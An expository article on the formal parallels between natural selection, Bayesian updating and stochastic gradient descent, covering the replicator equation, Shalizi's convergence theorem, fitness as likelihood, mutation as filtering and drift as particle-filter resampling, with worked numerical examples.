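# Natural selection as Bayesian updating and stochastic gradient descent as posterior sampling

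## Bayes' rule, natural selection and gradient descent: the background

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis in light of data. Natural selection and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual procedure for training neural networks, both have close mathematical ties to it. The replicator equation, which describes how selection alone changes the make-up of a population, has the same form as Bayes' rule. Some analyses conclude that SGD draws a network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour, from a distribution close to the one Bayes' rule would give.

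De Vladar and Barton (2011), in *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, blame several rediscoveries of old results on the lack of a common language between fields. Their example is the word "drift", which in population genetics means the random part of a change and in physics means the deterministic part.

### Bayes' rule

Write h for a hypothesis and D for the data. Bayes' rule is then

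P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the data. P(D | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The result, P(h | D), is the posterior. The denominator P(D), called the evidence, is the average of the likelihood over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to one.

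Suppose a drawer holds nine fair coins and one bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone takes a coin at random, tosses it three times and gets three heads. The prior is 0.9 for "fair" and 0.1 for "bent", and the likelihoods of three heads are 0.5³ = 0.125 and 0.8³ = 0.512. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 0.1125 for fair and 0.0512 for bent, and dividing each by their sum gives posteriors of about 0.69 and 0.31, so the coin is still probably fair. Updating after each toss, using each posterior as the next prior, gives the same result, with the probability of "fair" falling from 0.90 to 0.85, then 0.78, then 0.69.

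At every step, a hypothesis gains probability if its likelihood is above the current average and loses probability if it is below. Because Bayes' rule only multiplies existing probabilities, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever the data.

### Natural selection, mutation and drift

Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Some have longer legs, run faster, catch more prey and so leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too, so long legs spread over the generations. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument to three principles. Individuals vary, the variants differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The principles do not mention genes, or even organisms. Lewontin's examples include RNA molecules copying themselves in a test tube with an enzyme's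 help. When the experimenters added a chemical that slows the copying, the original molecule took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to original grows about forty-thousand-fold in an hour, provided the ingredients last.

Fitness is the expected number of offspring of a type. This definition works best where all types breed on the same schedule because, as philosophers have pointed out, a type can also spread by reproducing twice as fast as its rivals, with no more offspring per parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains that some writers use "natural selection" to mean the whole cycle of variation, inheritance and differential reproduction, while others mean only the part that fitness differences play in it. This ambiguity matters more here than the timing of reproduction, because a mathematical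 result about selection in the narrow sense need not hold for the whole cycle.

Selection on its own uses up variation. Mutation, or random copying error, is the ultimate source of new variants, and it typically occurs at a rate of about one in a million per gene copy per generation.

Genetic drift is random change in the shares of types that arises because a finite population is a finite sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Genetic Drift* compares it to a blindfolded person drawing coloured balls from an urn, where a large handful is more likely than a small one to roughly match the colours in the urn. The standard Wright–Fisher model has N organisms with two copies of each gene, and fills the next generation by drawing 2N copies at random from the parents' gene pool. If a variant with no effect on fitness has share p, its share in the next generation has mean p and variance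 p(1 − p)/(2N). For a variant at 50%, the typical change is 11 percentage points in a population of ten and about a third of a point in a population of ten thousand.

If no new mutations arrive, drift continues until the variant either disappears or reaches fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it. A new neutral mutation reaches fixation with probability 1/(2N). For a mutation with a fitness advantage s, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Population Genetics* (2006) gives the rule of thumb that selection determines the mutation's fate if 4N_e s is much larger than 1, and drift does if it is much smaller than 1. Here N_e is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift as the real one. Even a clearly useful mutation usually disappears by chance while it is still rare.

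### Stochastic gradient descent

Training a neural network takes n examples with known answers and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from those answers. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a particle detector. A simulator produces patterns of energy deposits, each with the label "electron" or "proton", and training means finding weights that make the average loss over the n patterns small. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. It points in the direction of steepest increase, so gradient descent takes a small step the opposite way,

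w ← w − η × gradient,

and repeats. Here w stands for all the weights together, and η (eta), the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Computing the gradient over all n examples before each step is slow when n is large, so SGD estimates it from a random mini-batch of B examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends starting with a B between 32 and 256. The estimate is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible mini-batches is the full gradient. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) traces this kind of estimate to the method of Robbins and Monro.

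A model with a single weight, w, illustrates the effect of mini-batch noise. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the loss for each is half its squared distance from w. The full gradient is w minus the mean of the numbers, 3, so gradient descent converges to w = 3. With mini-batches of two, the gradient is w minus the mean of the sampled pair. At w = 3 with a learning rate of 0.1, the pair (3, 6), whose mean is 4.5, moves w up to 3.15, while the pair (1, 2) moves it down to 2.85. With a constant learning rate, w keeps fluctuating around 3. Larger batches make the fluctuations smaller, much as larger populations have less genetic drift.

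### The loss as a negative log posterior

Taking logarithms turns the product in Bayes' rule into a sum. If the n examples are independent given the weights, then, up to a constant that does not depend on w,

−log posterior(w) = −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) − log prior(w),

where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its correct answer, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) the probability that the network with weights w gives to that answer. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, call the right-hand side the posterior energy, U(w), and point out that U divided by n is exactly the objective that engineers already minimise. The first term becomes the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for classifiers. The second becomes a regulariser, an extra penalty that keeps the weights from taking extreme values.

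The most common regulariser is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In plain SGD, this is equivalent to adding (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights) to the loss. The negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance σ² is (sum of squared weights)/2σ², again up to a constant, and matching the two gives λ = 1/(nσ²). Stronger weight decay therefore corresponds to a narrower prior, and if the prior is fixed, λ should decrease as the number of training examples n grows. *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature* (2019) derives the same equivalence for classifiers.

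In the one-weight example, suppose the four numbers are measurements of w with Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the prior on w is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The energy is w²/2 plus half the sum of the squared distances from w to the four numbers. The prior moves the minimum from 3 towards 0, so the energy is lowest at w = 12/5 = 2.4. The posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2.4 and variance 1/5.

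The equivalence is exact but limited. It requires a loss that is the negative logarithm of some probability, and not every loss is. It also concerns only the shape of the landscape, so it would hold equally for any other descent method. The lowest point of U is the most probable setting of the weights, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, whereas Bayesian inference seeks the whole distribution. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares Bayesian training methods with an ordinary baseline, SGD with weight decay, which it describes as a MAP approximation with a Gaussian prior.

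### Stationary distributions, temperature and entropy

The jittering weight and the drifting population are both Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the present one. Many Markov chains have a stationary distribution, a probability distribution over states that stays the same from one step to the next. For example, if a sunny day is followed by a rainy one with probability 0.1, and a rainy day by a sunny one with probability 0.3, then in the long run three days in four are sunny, whatever the weather was at the start.

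The stationary distribution that matters most here is the Boltzmann distribution from physics, in which the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−E/T), where E is its energy and T the temperature (in units that absorb Boltzmann's constant). With two states of energy 0 and 1, the lower one has probability 73% at T = 1 and 99.995% at T = 0.1, while at very high temperatures the two are almost equally likely. De Vladar and Barton compare this distribution with a classical formula for the gene frequencies of a finite population, in which the logarithm of mean fitness replaces minus the energy and 1/(2N) replaces the temperature. A small population size N therefore corresponds to a high temperature.

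A Bayesian posterior is a Boltzmann distribution too, since it is proportional to exp(−U). *Sampling the space of solutions of an artificial neural network* (2025) notes that the evidence is then the normalising constant, which physicists call the partition function. Adding a temperature T gives a distribution proportional to exp(−U/T), which is the ordinary posterior at T = 1 and concentrates on the MAP estimate as T falls to zero. Wenzel and colleagues interpret a temperature below 1 as counting each example 1/T times and sharpening the prior. A second convention, the tempered posterior in the strict sense, raises only the likelihood to a power and leaves the prior unchanged. Results in one convention do not transfer to the other without adjusting the prior.

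Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities pᵢ it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. With logarithms to base 2, a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0 bits. Of all distributions over the same states, the Boltzmann distribution has the lowest free energy, which is the average energy minus the temperature T times the entropy (here in natural logarithms). The energy term dominates at low temperature and the entropy term at high temperature.

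The Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ), measures how far one distribution, q, is from another, p. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. In the coin example, the divergence of the posterior from the prior is about 0.25 bits, which is a natural measure of how much we learn from the three heads. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.19 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Exact posteriors are infeasible to compute for modern networks, so variational methods, several of which Cheng and colleagues test, use the distribution from a simple family that has the smallest divergence from the true posterior.

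### Optimising and sampling

An optimiser looks for the single best point. In the one-weight example, it returns 2.4 and stops. A sampler visits points in proportion to their probability, so in the same example it returns a stream of values such as 2.1, 2.9 and 2.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.45. Wenzel and colleagues describe this as the difference between using one likely model and using all likely models. A Bayesian forecast averages the predictions of many networks drawn from the posterior.

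Optimisation and sampling can favour different regions of a landscape. If a landscape has a narrow valley of width 1 and energy 0, and a broad valley of width 10 and energy 1, an optimiser that finds the lowest point ends in the narrow valley. At T = 1, a sampler is in the broad valley about 79% of the time, because ten times the width outweighs the factor exp(−1) = 0.37. At T = 0.1, the sampler is also nearly always in the narrow valley. Networks with many weights have valleys that differ enormously in volume, so it matters whether training resembles optimisation or sampling.

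A small change to gradient descent turns it into a sampler. Singh and Jakob (2024), in *MCMC*, describe stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, whose update is

w ← w − (ε/2) × gradient of U + √ε × ξ,

where ε is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise of variance 1. The noise has to match the step size in just this way for the weights to settle, when the steps are small, into the posterior. Ordinary SGD has noise as well, but nobody tuned it for that purpose; it comes from the choice of mini-batch, and its size and direction depend on the data. Whether it nonetheless does the work of ξ is a question for calculation and experiment.

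Samplers don't need gradients. The Metropolis algorithm makes a random change to the current state and keeps it if it raises some score L. If the change lowers the score to L*, the algorithm keeps it with probability L*/L. Provided the random changes favour no direction, after many rounds the algorithm visits states in proportion to their score. De Vladar and Barton remark that this is a simple form of selection, in which random variation is followed by a test that favours the better variant but sometimes accepts a worse one.

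*Bayes and Darwin* (Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, 2022) reports equivalences between Bayesian learning and evolution in both their basic equations and their algorithms, and suggests that a unified view of the two theories is emerging. Evolution and SGD nevertheless work through different mechanisms. An evolving population holds many variants at once, which survive or die, and its mutations arise without regard to whether they would be improvements. SGD usually keeps a single set of weights and calculates from training examples which direction reduces the loss. It is therefore an open question whether selection and training are the same mode of learning, even if both have the mathematics of inference.

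## The replicator equation and Bayes' rule

Suppose type i makes up a share xᵢ of a population, and each individual of that type leaves fᵢ offspring on average and then dies. In the next generation, the share of type i is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ × fᵢ / f̄,

where f̄, the mean fitness, is the average of the fitnesses weighted by the shares. This is the discrete replicator equation. It covers selection and nothing else, so offspring are exact copies of their parents and the population is large enough for chance to average out. Bayes' rule for a hypothesis Hᵢ and evidence E,

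P(Hᵢ | E) = P(Hᵢ) × P(E | Hᵢ) / P(E),

has the same kinds of quantity in the same positions. Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, gives the correspondence as a dictionary:

| Replicator equation | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|
| share before selection, xᵢ | prior, P(Hᵢ) |
| fitness, fᵢ | likelihood, P(E given Hᵢ) |
| mean fitness, f̄ | evidence, or marginal likelihood, P(E) |
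| share after selection, xᵢ′ | posterior, P(Hᵢ given E) |

The denominators correspond because both are weighted averages.

### Two generations of selection

If three types have constant fitnesses of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5 and starting frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the mean fitness is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.05 in the first generation and about 1.17 in the second.

| Type | Fitness | Share at the start | After one generation | After two |
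|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.408 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.429 | 0.551 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.041 |

A problem about coins gives the same shares. In a box of coins, 50% are fair, 30% land heads three times in four and 20% land heads one time in four. Someone draws a coin and tosses it, and it lands heads. The likelihoods are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, half the fitnesses in the table, and the posteriors are 0.476, 0.429 and 0.095. A second head with the same coin gives the shares in the table's last column.

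Halving every fitness leaves the shares unchanged because it also halves the mean fitness. Only relative fitness affects the shares, so a fitness of 1.5 can serve as a likelihood even though no probability exceeds one. Bayes' rule has no counterpart to the growth or decline of the population as a whole.

The mean fitness disappears altogether from a comparison of two types. The odds of B against A are 0.6 at the start, then 0.9, then 1.35, multiplying by 1.5 each time. In logarithms,

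ln(xᵢ′/xⱼ′) = ln(xᵢ/xⱼ) + ln(fᵢ/fⱼ),

so each generation adds a fixed amount, here 0.405, to the log odds. Independent pieces of evidence add up in the same way in Bayesian inference. While fitnesses stay constant, the contest between A and B would run identically if C did not exist.

A fourth type with a share of zero would stay at zero after any number of generations, even with a fitness of 10, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Baez and Pollard (2015), in *Relative Entropy in Biological Systems*, count this as a limitation of replicator equations, which therefore cannot model mutation or any other source of novelty.

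### Repeated data and fresh data

If the fitnesses stay constant for t generations, the share of type i becomes proportional to xᵢ × fᵢᵗ, which is the prior times the t-th power of the likelihood. This is a tempered posterior, in which the data count t times. After ten generations, type B has 97% of the population. A statistician who had seen one head would give the corresponding coin a probability of only 43%, and would need nine more heads to reach 97%. The replicator equation gives the same result for ten heads as for one head counted ten times. So under constant conditions, selection keeps concentrating the population on the fittest type without any new information about how the types would do under other conditions.

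In a changing environment, successive generations do resemble fresh data. Suppose the fitnesses above hold in wet years, and B and C swap fitnesses in dry years, so that B has 0.5 and C has 1.5. A wet year corresponds to a head and a dry year to a tail. After one wet year and one dry year, the shares of A, B and C are 0.571, 0.257 and 0.171. Type A, which does equally well in both, has gained on the others.

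Now suppose that 60% of years are wet. Type A takes over, even though it averages only 1.0 offspring a year and type B averages 1.1. In ten typical years, six wet and four dry, one B individual leaves 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴ = 0.71 descendants, against 1 for A. Growth multiplies over generations, so the average logarithm of fitness decides the outcome. In the coin problem, this corresponds to tossing a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, which is not among the coins in the box. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true frequencies, in natural logarithms, is 0.020 for the fair coin, 0.054 for the one that favours heads and 0.274 for the one that favours tails, so the fair coin is the closest. The differences between these divergences equal the differences in average log fitness. Relative to type A, type B halves about every 20 years and type C in under three.

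### Shalizi's convergence theorem

Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, proves a far more general version of this result. There may be infinitely many hypotheses, all of them may be wrong, and each observation may depend on the earlier ones in complicated ways. An appendix explains that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation if a hypothesis's fitness is the probability it assigns to the newest observation given the previous ones. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection without variation in a fluctuating environment.

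Shalizi recalls in a blog post, *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), that the idea came from a 2003 seminar on combining classifiers. The seminar discussed a method in which each classifier's weight fell exponentially with the number of errors it made. Shalizi noticed that a very large genetic algorithm, a program that breeds solutions to a problem, would do the same if it had no mutation or recombination. The next day it became clear that the argument also worked for Bayes' rule, with likelihoods in place of error counts.

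The central quantity in the theorem is h(θ), the rate per observation at which the divergence between hypothesis θ and the true process grows, and h* is the lowest such rate among the hypotheses that the prior allows. Under Shalizi's assumptions, the logarithm of the posterior density at θ, divided by the number of observations, converges to h* − h(θ). Any hypothesis with h(θ) above h* therefore loses probability exponentially, at rate h(θ) − h*. A group of hypotheses declines at the rate of its best member, provided the prior gives little enough weight to the badly behaved ones in the group. In evolutionary terms, selection concentrates the population on the types with the highest long-run fitness and depletes its diversity.

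One assumption is that the average log-likelihood of each hypothesis converges. Another restricts the prior. Shalizi added it because an early version of the proof wrongly implied that Bayesian updating always converges on the best hypothesis, although Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had already shown that it can fail. The proof had overlooked hypotheses that are very bad in the long run but fit well for a long time. Shalizi's example is a model that repeats the first 13,127 observations forever. It fits perfectly until the data stop matching, and by then a model that repeats the first 26,254 can take its place. The prior must give such models so little weight that they never dominate. The weight it can safely give them depends on the process that generates the data, so nobody can check the condition by examining the prior alone.

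Even when the conditions hold, the posterior need not concentrate on any one hypothesis. Shalizi gives the example of a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. The hypotheses are models that predict the next digit from the last k digits, for every finite k, and always give both digits a positive probability. A longer memory always allows a better fit, so every model eventually loses its probability to models with longer memories. The predictions of the whole posterior still converge to the true probabilities. But every model allows a single one between two zeros, which the source can never produce, so the posterior is always wrong about whether this pattern is possible.

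### Continuous time and the falling divergence

Harper's paper, which first circulated in 2009, reached the same correspondence independently and extended it to populations that change continuously. In one discrete generation, the share of type i changes by xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)/f̄. Removing the positive factor 1/f̄ alters the speed at which the population moves but not the path, and leaves the continuous replicator equation,

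dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄).

Fitness is now a growth rate. With constant rates, the share of type i at time t is proportional to xᵢ(0) × exp(fᵢt), so fitness corresponds to the log-likelihood in Bayes' rule. Pathiraja and Wacker (2024), in *Connections between sequential Bayesian inference and evolutionary dynamics*, point out that statisticians use the same continuous path to turn a prior into a posterior gradually when the two are very different. With log-likelihoods as fitnesses, the population matches the prior at time 0 and the posterior at time 1, and passes through tempered posteriors in between. At time 1/2, for instance, the three types above have shares of 0.496, 0.364 and 0.140.

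Harper's main result concerns populations in which the fitness of each type may depend on the shares of all the others. An evolutionarily stable state is a mix of types, x̂, that nearby mixes cannot displace. More exactly, if the population is at some other mix x close to x̂, a small group with the composition x̂ has a higher average fitness than the population itself:

Σ x̂ᵢ fᵢ(x) > Σ xᵢ fᵢ(x).

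The proof uses the divergence of the stable mix from the current one, D = Σ x̂ᵢ ln(x̂ᵢ/xᵢ). Only the current shares change, so the rate of change of D is −Σ x̂ᵢ × (dxᵢ/dt)/xᵢ. By the replicator equation, this equals −Σ x̂ᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the right-hand side of the inequality minus the left. The divergence therefore falls near x̂ exactly when x̂ is evolutionarily stable. The theorem applies to mixes in which every type is present, and Harper also proves a version for discrete generations.

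A population of two types illustrates the theorem. Each type's fitness is 2 minus its own share, so each does better when it is rare, and the stable mix is half and half. Starting from a share of 20%, the first type rises to 27% and then 34% in two discrete generations, and the divergence falls from 0.22 to 0.12 to 0.06. Harper calls the divergence the potential information of the population, and Baez and Pollard interpret it as the information the population has "left to learn". They trace the mathematics to Ethan Akin's work on population genetics in the 1970s, well before anyone presented it as inference.

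Selection does not always reduce the divergence. Baez and Pollard show that the divergence from a fixed target mix never rises if and only if a group with the target composition would always be at least as fit as the current population. If the members of a population play rock–paper–scissors, with equal stakes for winning and losing, an even mix and the current population both always have an average fitness of zero. Selection then keeps changing the shares of the three strategies, but they circle the even mix indefinitely at a constant divergence from it.

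### Why Bayes' rule is the special case

The replicator equation allows fitness to be frequency-dependent, meaning that it varies with the make-up of the population. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, the fitness of "rock" depends on how many others play "scissors". Ordinary Bayesian inference has no equivalent, because the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data does not depend on how many people believe a rival hypothesis. Harper concludes that Bayesian inference is formally a special case of the replicator equation, and in a blog post Shalizi calls it a very limited one.

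The two can still be matched for a single generation, because any set of positive fitnesses at a given moment can serve as likelihoods. But in the next generation, the new shares produce new fitnesses. In Bayesian terms, the statistician's model of the data would change with the statistician's own beliefs.

Pathiraja and Wacker study a mild form of this in continuous time. In their model, a trait's fitness depends on how well the trait fits a stream of data, and an extra term can favour traits close to the population average or far from it. Without the extra term, fitness is a log-likelihood and the population follows the exact Bayesian solution. Departing from that solution can be useful when the statistician's model of the process is biased, because the settings that minimise the long-run error and also give a correct estimate of its size then usually include the extra term. They prove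 this only for a linear model with Gaussian noise and a single variable.

The relationship is therefore one-way. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) stresses that Shalizi claimed that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, and that the reverse does not hold. The equation describes the share of the total held by anything that grows in proportion to its current amount. Baez and Pollard mention restaurants as possible replicators, with restaurant chains as the types, but few people would call the growth of restaurant chains Bayesian inference. The update is not specific to probabilities either. Shalizi notes that all but one of the main convergence results would also hold for schemes that multiply weights according to some other measure of error, provided the average error converges.

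Iacovacci also objects that the match covers only selection in infinite populations and leaves out mutation and genetic drift. Iacovacci instead compares each mutant offspring to the treated subject in a natural experiment, and its parent to the control.

### Fitness as a likelihood

Other recent work tries to get more out of the match. Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp (2025), in *Redefining Fitness*, propose to define fitness as a likelihood. Their complaint about the usual definition, relative reproductive success, is that it is circular, since a type is fitter because it reproduced more and reproduced more because it is fitter. It also gives the wrong answer about a well-camouflaged butterfly that happens to be eaten before it breeds. On their definition, the fitness of type s in environmental state e is

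w(s, e) = α(e) × p(e | s),

where p(e | s) is the probability that the type, regarded as a model of the environment, gives to that state. The factor α(e) is the same for all types and cancels from relative fitness. In the example of wet and dry years, α is 2 and the probabilities are those of the coins.

The long-run growth rate of a type is then the average of ln α, minus the entropy of the environment, minus the divergence of the type's model from the true frequencies. Only the divergence differs between types, so selection favours the type with the most accurate implicit model. Bettencourt and colleagues use this to derive conditions for the evolution of cooperation. They state that the match is exact only for asexual organisms that have one copy of each gene, reproduce in discrete generations and evolve by selection alone.

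One of their conclusions needs a qualification. In their example with two tasks and two environmental states, an individual has a fitness of 2 if its task suits the state and ½ if it does not. They conclude that the share of individuals doing each task comes to match the frequency of the state it suits, but they derive this by letting selection run to completion separately in each state. If the state instead varies from generation to generation and one state occurs 70% of the time, the replicator equation implies that the odds in favour of the task suited to the more common state grow by a factor of about 1.7 per generation on average. That task eventually takes over completely, as expected from Shalizi's theorem.

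A deeper difficulty is that many sets of fitnesses do not fit the definition. Ruiz-Serra, Ay and Harré (2026) prove this in *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* for two-player games in which strategies grow according to their expected payoffs. Interpreting the payoffs as Bayesian evidence requires treating each strategy as a prediction of the opponent's action, with probabilities that add up to one. If one strategy has a higher payoff than another against every action, its probabilities would all have to be higher, so the two sets could not both add up to one.

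The same arithmetic applies to types and environments. If a variant of type B leaves 10% more offspring than B in both wet and dry years, it cannot assign a higher probability than B to both kinds of year, so no choice of α makes the two types rival models of the weather. The match can fail even when no type dominates another in this way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that if a player has more strategies than the opponent has actions, almost no payoff table qualifies. Types A, B and C outnumber the two kinds of year, but they qualify because their fitnesses are exact multiples of coin probabilities. Adding an environmental state that never occurs and assigning the missing probability to it always repairs the match. The less fertile type then counts as a worse forecaster because it assigns probability to a state that never occurs, which is a strange way to describe lower fertility.

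Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also examine an alternative fitness function that has a Bayesian interpretation in every game. It replaces the probabilities of the opponent's actions with their logarithms. Coordination games behave much as before, but a strategy that is strictly better than all the others now dies out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, cooperation takes over. Each payoff acts as the number of times a strategy predicts an action, so a strategy with larger payoffs makes more predictions, which are less likely to all come true. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against treating the Bayesian version as better, since it also eliminates cooperation in games where cooperating is the better strategy. The replicator equation can therefore lead to opposite outcomes, depending on how fitness is defined.

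*Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (Lloyd, 2025) proposes a physical reason why fitness might be a likelihood. It considers organisms that extract work from an energy source whose states occur with probabilities p. The best way to extract work depends on p, and an organism's method implies probabilities q, whether or not the organism represents them. If q differs from p, the organism loses work equal to the temperature times the divergence of q from p. Under Bayesian updating, the same divergence is subtracted from a hypothesis's average growth rate. Lloyd concludes that the population performs Bayesian inference if reproduction is proportional to the work extracted.

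Lloyd derives an equality between averages over many states of the environment, while Bayes' rule applies to each observation. The match is exact only if the growth rate equals the work divided by the temperature, and with any other constant of proportionality the population follows a tempered posterior. Lloyd offers no measurements of real organisms, so how closely their reproduction tracks the energy they extract is an open question. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, does not assume this physical link and treats natural selection, Bayesian updating and SGD as special cases of one equation for change.

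## Mutation and finite populations: selection as filtering

With mutation, a parent of type j sometimes has offspring of another type. Write Qⱼᵢ for the probability that an offspring of a type-j parent is of type i. The share of type i in the next generation is then

xᵢ′ = Σⱼ xⱼ fⱼ Qⱼᵢ / f̄.

This is the replicator–mutator equation. Selection first multiplies each share by fⱼ/f̄, which is still a Bayesian update with fitness as the likelihood. Mutation then moves a fraction of each share to the other types.

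Selection and mutation together are not a Bayesian update. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with zero probability stays at zero, whereas mutation can introduce a type that was absent from the population. With mutation, the odds of B against A also depend on more than the fitnesses of A and B, because both types receive mutants from C.

Suppose that, for the three types from before, with fitnesses of 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5, 98% of offspring have their parent's type and 1% have each of the other two types.

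| Type | Share at the start | After selection | After mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.472 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.429 | 0.426 |
| C | 0.200 | 0.095 | 0.102 |

The last figure for B, for instance, is 98% of 0.429 plus 1% of 0.476 and 1% of 0.095.

### Tracking a hidden state

Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, recognised this as filtering, a standard calculation for hidden Markov models. In these models, an unseen state changes at random with known probabilities, and each observation depends on the current state. Filtering computes the probabilities of the current state from the observations so far. It alternates between an update step, which applies Bayes' rule to the newest observation, and a prediction step, which allows for the chance that the state has changed since.

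In the coin version of the example, someone tosses a coin from the box and then, with probability 2%, secretly swaps it for one of the other two kinds. After one head, the "after selection" column gives the probabilities for the coin that was just tossed, and the last column gives the prediction for the coin that will be tossed next. The replicator–mutator equation maps one such prediction to the next. Akyıldız also gives a version that starts and ends just after selection, and calls it the mutator–replicator equation. It describes the same population, counted at a different point in the life cycle.

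The mean fitness still corresponds to the evidence. Its product over the generations gives the probability of the whole sequence of observations, up to a constant. (Akyıldız's note has a sum here, but it should be a product.) Akyıldız suggests using this product to compare mutation mechanisms on the same fitness landscape.

Mutation lets a population adapt much faster when conditions change. Suppose fifty wet years are followed by a run of dry ones, in which B and C swap fitnesses. With selection alone, the wet years reduce C to about one individual in 10²⁴, so it would be extinct in any real population. Even in an infinite population, C would need 88 dry years to become the most common type. With 2% mutation, the wet years leave 95.6% of the population at B, 2.9% at A and 1.5% at C, and C becomes the most common type after four dry years. However, mean fitness at the end of the wet years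 is 1.47 with mutation, compared with 1.5 without it.

Akyıldız concludes that evolution in this model works more like a tracking algorithm than a learning one, where learning means estimating fixed parameters. Under mild conditions, the influence of old observations on a filter declines exponentially, so the population reflects recent environments and mutations much more than its whole history.

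### Offspring sampling as resampling

Exact filtering requires a probability for every possible state, which is usually infeasible. A particle filter instead keeps a sample of N guesses about the state, called particles, and estimates each state's probability as the share of particles in that state. Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths (2017), in *Evolution in Mind*, point out that the particle filter's central step is formally the Wright–Fisher model with selection. *Genealogical processes of sequential Monte Carlo methods and other non-neutral population models* (2024) includes mutation in the correspondence.

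| Step | Wright–Fisher population | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | N individuals, each of some type | N particles, each a guess about the hidden state |
| Evaluation | each individual has a fitness | each particle gets a weight, the likelihood of the new observation |
| Sampling | each of N offspring has a random parent, chosen in proportion to fitness | each of N new particles copies a random old one, chosen in proportion to weight |
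| Change | offspring sometimes mutate | particles move at random according to the model of the hidden state |

Statisticians also use biological terms. *Central limit theorem for sequential Monte Carlo methods* divides a particle filter into mutation, correction and selection steps. It also reports that two common resampling schemes came from work on genetic algorithms and that statisticians later rediscovered them.

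In the example, type B makes up 42.6% of an infinite population after one generation. In a population of 100 individuals, each carrying one copy of the gene, the number of B offspring is random, with a mean of 42.6 and a standard deviation of 4.9. Geneticists would call the deviation from the mean genetic drift, and statisticians would call it Monte Carlo error. As a share of the population, it typically shrinks in proportion to the square root of the population size, so halving it takes four times as many individuals.

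*Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017) explains that resampling always makes the estimate of the present state worse, because it replaces exact weights with random numbers of copies. It improves later estimates, because without it nearly all the weight ends up on a few particles. Engineers can reduce the sampling noise with schemes such as systematic resampling, which keeps the number of copies of each particle within one of its expected value. In the Wright–Fisher model, every offspring draws its parent independently, so the sampling noise is not reduced.

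Drift can also make a particle filter inaccurate when no new data arrive. A Bayesian's probabilities should then stay the same, but a particle filter that keeps resampling behaves like a population under neutral drift. Without mutation, 100 particles that start with 50 at A, 30 at B and 20 at C eventually all end up at the same type, and the chance that it is C is one in five. Suchow and colleagues use this drift as a model of forgetting. While someone looks at a shape, the evidence keeps the particles stable, and once the shape disappears, the memory drifts. They fitted the model to data on how many objects people remember after a delay, using a version with 48 particles and a threshold below which a memory is inaccessible.

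When the data are informative, errors need not accumulate. Del Moral and Gerber (2026), in *A perturbation theory for Feynman–Kac models and their particle interpretations*, study a general class of processes that includes these filters. They show that if no single step adds an error larger than Δ, the total error at any later time is at most a constant times Δ × log(1 + 1/Δ). Their conditions mainly require selection to remove particles that stray too far from the data, and the bound can hold even if the mutation step is unstable by itself.

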